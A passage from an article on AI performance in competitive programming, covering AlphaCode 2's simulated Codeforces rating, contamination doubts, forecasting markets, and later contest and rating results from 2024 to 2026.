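Tests of other models made the suspicion reasonable. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), published the same month, compared GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems from before and after September 2021, when most of its training data ended. GPT-4 did much worse on the newer problems at every level of difficulty. Newer problems might be slightly harder at the same rating, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 had seen many of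 the older problems, or solutions to them, during training.

This comparison shows how much having old problems in the training data can raise a model's score, and why a percentile measured on published problems is only as reliable as the developer's control over that data. It is not evidence that AlphaCode 2 had the same advantage. GPT-4's developers had not kept old Codeforces problems out of its training data for this comparison, whereas Leblond's team said it had excluded the test problems and checked for copies.

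A live rated contest would have removed most of these doubts. The problems would have been new to everyone, except for any that resembled older ones. Google DeepMind would have needed enough hardware to write the programs in time, and Codeforces would have counted the wrong attempts and calculated the rating itself. Entering every eligible contest for a few months would have ruled out the selection of favourable ones. Several users asked for live contests. One wanted enough of them for a narrow confidence interval, and compared the idea to the chess computer Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov. Perhaps a dozen contests would have been enough to distinguish a rating of 1630 from one of 1900, but not to estimate the percentile within a few points.

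The team answered the questions about contamination in that discussion but did not take up the proposal, and there is no public record of AlphaCode 2 entering a live rated contest. Chilli, who had also suggested a live evaluation, guessed that the team's "hands are tied". A timed result came only with a later system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, at the 2025 world finals for university teams. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have earned second place.

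## Forecasting questions and later results, 2024 to 2026

Anyone forecasting Codeforces ratings in December 2023 had two points to draw a line through. DeepMind had announced AlphaCode, with its 1238, in February 2022, and Chilli's reconstruction put AlphaCode 2 at 1630 when it came out 22 months later. That gives

(1630 − 1238) / 22 ≈ 18 points a month.

At this pace, AI would pass the Grandmaster threshold of 2400 around July 2027 and reach 2727 around January 2029. If AlphaCode 2 was rated 1900 instead, as Google DeepMind's choice of titles implied, the pace is about 30 points a month, and the dates move to spring 2025 and March 2026.

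OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for its model o3 in December 2024, according to Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*. That was 15 months earlier than on the faster line and four years earlier than on the slower one.

Three months earlier, the slower line had looked about right. It implied a rating of about 1790 for September 2024. That month, OpenAI reported 1673 for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and 1807 for a version with extra training on programming. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published the following February, OpenAI reported that a hand-built selection process raised the 1807 to 2214, and that o3 reached 2724. Going from 1630 to 2724 in a year takes about 91 points a month, five times the earlier pace.

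### Questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one community figure. Manifold runs markets in play money, and most of its markets on contest programming had fewer than 30 traders, so one person could move the price a lot. No question open before December 2023 seems to have mentioned a Codeforces rating. People asked about solve rates, medals and victories, and AlphaCode 2's simulated 85th percentile result could not settle any of those questions.

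| Question | Could AlphaCode 2 count? | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: when will an AI solve over 80% of competition-level problems at the first try? | No, it used up to ten submissions | Median 8 April 2027 in July 2025, 26 May 2027 in October 2025 | Still open in October 2025 |
| Metaculus: when will an AI win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)? | Yes, but Google DeepMind published no IOI score | Last median 28 November 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
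| Manifold: IOI gold before 2025? | As above | About 40% in 2023, 29% in September 2024, under 10% in November 2024 | No |
| Metaculus: will an AI win a Codeforces contest in 2024? | No, its test contests were from 2023 | 1% at the end | No |
| Manifold: will AI beat the best humans by the end of 2023, or of 2024? | Perhaps in form, but it was far too weak | For 2024, 7% in September 2024 | o3, the best of 2024, was far below the top human |
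| Manifold: will an AI pass 3985, the top human rating, by the end of 2025? | No, far too weak | 69%, then 42%, in January 2025; 25% in July 2025 | Google's best was 3455 in February 2026 |
| Manifold: what percentile will AI reach each year, at no more than $80 a contest? | No, it was too costly and never entered live | 45th percentile for 2025 | 0% for any year without a qualifying entrant |

The oldest of these, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), concerns the hardest section of APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. Between July and October 2025, its median forecast date became seven weeks later, although AI systems reached gold-medal scores at two major contests during that period. The number of forecasters rose only from 139 to 141, so most had probably not looked at the question again.

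A threshold like 80% also means little without a fixed set of problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models one attempt at each of a set of recent contest problems. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of those rated above 3000 for difficulty.

The market closest to AlphaCode's measure was Manifold's *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate*, which was about solving 90% of the CodeContests problems with unlimited samples and ten submissions. It had nine traders. In March 2026, its prices still implied a 17% chance that this had happened before 2025, including 1% for "before 2023", which one commenter had described as free money.

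RyanBeck's (2024) Metaculus question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, opened less than four weeks after AlphaCode 2's launch and drew forecasts from 489 people. The final forecast was about 1%, the same as for Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* a year before. Forecasters may have started higher. Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast as 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, and averages this over time. The question page shows a community score of 89.8, which is about what a steady forecast of 7% would have earned. Scepticism was reasonable in any case, because beating 99.5% of a field of 8,000, as AlphaCode 2 did in its two best contests, still leaves about 40 people ahead.

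The "best humans" markets had vaguer conditions. For 2024, Manifold's *Will AI outcompete best humans in competitive programming* required DeepMind or anyone else to "provide evidence" of beating the best human competitors, and its description cited AlphaCode's median result as the starting point. AlphaCode had reached that median in a simulation, which suggests that a company's own simulation could have been enough. The 2023 version had the same problem, and 31 people traded on a separate market about whether it would resolve consistently with its description. That market resolved to 80%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

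The best market for comparing forecasts before and after AlphaCode 2 is Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which had 245 traders. It stood at about 40% in 2023 and 29% in September 2024. The approaching deadline explains some of the fall, but traders clearly didn't think gold was close, even after AlphaCode 2. One trader had taken GPT-4's poor Codeforces result as a "definite reason to update towards No". Another replied that language models seem to improve suddenly on particular tasks, and that the next large model might be very strong with some fine-tuning. The second trader was more accurate, but the market still resolved No.

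### How wording decided outcomes

The underlying IOI question had been on Metaculus since September 2022. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) allowed an AI five hours for each set of three problems and 50 submissions per problem, with no limit on computing. The problems had to come from the most recent IOI, and the AI could not train on them or use the internet. It did not have to enter the event itself.

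The question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the community's last median forecast. The resolution was almost certainly based on o3's gold-level score on the 2024 problems. Manifold's companion market, which asked about gold before 2026, resolved Yes. In its comments, a trader cited the OpenAI paper that reported the score and complained that nobody had noticed it for a month.

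OpenAI had run o3 on those problems months after the event. Its live entry in 2024, o1-ioi, placed only in the 49th percentile, but when OpenAI raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just enough for gold. AI therefore reached IOI gold in September 2024 with 10,000 submissions per problem, in February 2025 with 50 in a simulation, and in the summer of 2025 with 50 during the event. Only the first result would have resolved Manifold's 2024 market to Yes. One trader lost after buying Yes when OpenAI announced o3 in December, hoping that someone would get access and run the test before New Year.

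Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, the percentile question, had 11 traders. Its creator set a cap of $80 a contest to exclude "massive computations (similar to AlphaCode)". AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs per problem. At that maximum, it would have had to write at least 75,000 programs per dollar to stay within the cap in a contest of six or seven problems. By mid-2025 the cap hardly mattered. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2116 and paid about ten cents per problem to run it, or less than a dollar a contest.

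The obstacle was now entering live contests, because the creator wanted a fully automated agent that read problems and submitted programs through Codeforces itself. Comments on Manifold favored real participation over virtual contests. In June 2025 the creator added that a year without such an agent would resolve to 0%. Traders forecast the 45th percentile for 2025 when OpenAI had already put o3 at the 99.8th, presumably because they saw a good chance that nobody would enter a qualifying agent.

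Two markets on AI's Codeforces rating at the end of 2025 required different evidence. Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* required a laboratory to announce and verify a rating above 3985. The other, on the year's top score, required only a credible announcement, even for an unreleased model. In April 2025 both stood at 68% or 69%, the second for a score of 4000 or more, so traders evidently gave the difference little weight. Another year at o3's pace would have brought AI to about 3800, and traders seem to have expected slightly faster progress. The first market had opened at similar odds, but it had only three traders then. In July, with 25 traders, it stood at 25%.

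The word "verified" in a forecasting question can change how it resolves. *When Elo Lies* cites DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model whose developers first reported a rating of 2029. A later report gave 1530 for the same version, and Zheng and colleagues rated it at 1442. A question about passing 2000 would have resolved Yes on the first figure and No on the others.

### What replaced AlphaCode 2's approach

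o3 did not do away with sampling and selection, at least in its Codeforces test. OpenAI drew 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions, a limit it took from AlphaCode. On problem E of a contest called *Good Bye 2023*, with a difficulty of 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included one of them about 5% of the time, yet the system's first submission passed. OpenAI's breakdown lists 73 of 102 problems as solved, and on 11 of those, ten random picks would more likely than not have failed.

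The big change was that individual programs were correct far more often. On most of the problems that o3 solved, hundreds of its samples were correct, and on many of the easier ones nearly all were. Testing on the worked examples alone had eliminated about 95% of AlphaCode 2's programs. OpenAI attributed the improvement to further reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's method for rating o3 was also more conservative in some ways than the one used for AlphaCode 2. OpenAI used 12 contests that included strong entrants, either Div. 1 or open to everyone, all more recent than o3's training data. For each problem solved, it gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts, which removed most of o3's speed advantage. It then chose the rating that made o3's places in all the contests most probable. That rating would have put o3 among the top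 200 active contestants, but the best humans solved over 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with 72% for o3.

CodeElo, a benchmark from early 2025, calculates a model's performance rating for each contest and averages the ratings. Zheng and colleagues objected that CodeElo relies on archived problems, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, they collected problems during contests, before solutions appeared online.

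They also doubted the claim that models now outperformed elite humans. They rated o4-mini-high at 2116 without tools, about 600 points below the ratings above 2700 reported for such models with tools. Most models fell below 1500 on problems that depend on a single new insight, such as those about games. Even o4-mini-high dropped to around 1500 on interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge. OpenAI had left one contest out of its test of o3 because an interactive problem in it was inconvenient to grade.

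The zero on hard problems was partly due to the number of attempts, since o3, with 1,162 samples and ten submissions, had solved three problems rated above 3000. Submission rules can also change a model's rating even when its programs stay the same. In *When Elo Lies*, submitting the failures before the correct program rather than after lowered one model's rating by 394 points in a single contest. Another model's average loss grew from 17 to 70 points as the number of attempts rose from three to nine.

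Hand-built selection methods continued to help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b to generate many programs, then grouped the programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. The method is close to AlphaCode 2's pipeline but uses a reasoning model, and it reached gold level on the IOI 2025 problems.

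### Contests and ratings since 2025

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, and OpenAI had not trained a model for the event. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, while the best human team solved 11 and Gemini solved 10. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the first answer was correct on 11 problems and the ninth was correct on the hardest. In September 2024, a Manifold market had given a 14% chance that AI would beat the best humans at the IOI, the university finals or a Codeforces contest before 2025. The university finals result came about nine months after that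 deadline.

Ratings rose too, though companies still calculated them themselves. dhuamanilu (2026) reported on Codeforces that Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 3455 in February 2026 without tools. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the test covered 222 problems rated above 1500 in difficulty, from contests between April and October 2025. The model had one attempt at each, which answers the doubt about repeated attempts. But the problems had been public for months, and Google DeepMind did not explain how it turned the results into a rating.

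The rise from o3's 2727 to 3455 took 14 months, or 52 points a month. This was slower than traders had expected in April 2025, but much faster than either line from December 2023, which would have reached about 2100 or 2700 by then.

In July 2026 an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500* (2026), reported a rating above 3500 for Solvita, a system from Nanjing University, Tsinghua University and other institutions. Solvita combines a language model with separate agents that plan, write, test and try to break each program, and it stores what they learn for later problems. *Solvita* (2026) describes the rating as an average of estimates made by inserting the system into the standings of past participants, not an official account rating. The rating would be a weak basis for resolving a question that required verification.

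Live results are harder to dispute. In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring many of the world's best contestants to Japan. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the system solved three of the five problems quickly and the other two after being stuck for hours. It scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's models, said they could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

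The IOI followed in August. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, NVIDIA reports that its system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top human scored 498.27, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 361.12.

A small test in November 2026 used a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 Div. 1 contestants had solved. The winner, Kevin114514 (rated 3659), got it accepted just under 110 minutes into the contest. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports that five days later, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. The models worked offline, and the problem was newer than their training data. The models had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had seven in two hours. The testers compared the programs with a slow but reliable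 solution on 10,000 small cases and found no errors, but they did not submit them to Codeforces.
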